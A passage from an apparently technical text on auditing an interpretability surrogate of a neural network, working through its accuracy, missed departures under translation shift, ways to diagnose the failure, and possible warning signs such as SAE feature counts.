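The surrogate's 82% accuracy is only two points above the 80% that someone would score by assuming that translation changes nothing. Measured against that assumption, its target-model skill is only 1 − 36/40 = 0.1. Six of the 8 departures it predicted were real, so its warnings are worth checking. But it missed 34 of the 40 departures, which are the cases an auditor most wants to know about. With so few departures, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% it caught runs from about 7% to 29%, so a builder who expects departures to be rare should collect more inputs.

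The next step is to find out why the surrogate failed on the shifted inputs. The builder can refit the readout on half of the 200 inputs, keeping the same features, and test it on the other half. If fidelity recovers, the features still carry the necessary information. Either the old weights no longer applied or a feature had changed its meaning, and reading the texts that activate each feature should show which. If fidelity doesn't recover, the builder can fit a flexible model to the full activations, which will probably take more than 200 inputs. If that model succeeds, the surrogate's features are missing something that predicts the network's answers. After any repair, the surrogate needs to be tested on new prompts because the original 200 are no longer unfamiliar.

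Once in use, the surrogate will also receive inputs that no test set covered. Some signs of such a shift are visible without running any comparison. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks activated more SAE features than failed ones. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that, in all three models they tested, the SAE's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more when the text was shuffled. Neither result shows that a surrogate becomes less reliable when such signs appear. The builder can check this on the 200 prompts by comparing the number of active features and the reconstruction error on the 36 prompts the surrogate got wrong with those on the other 164.
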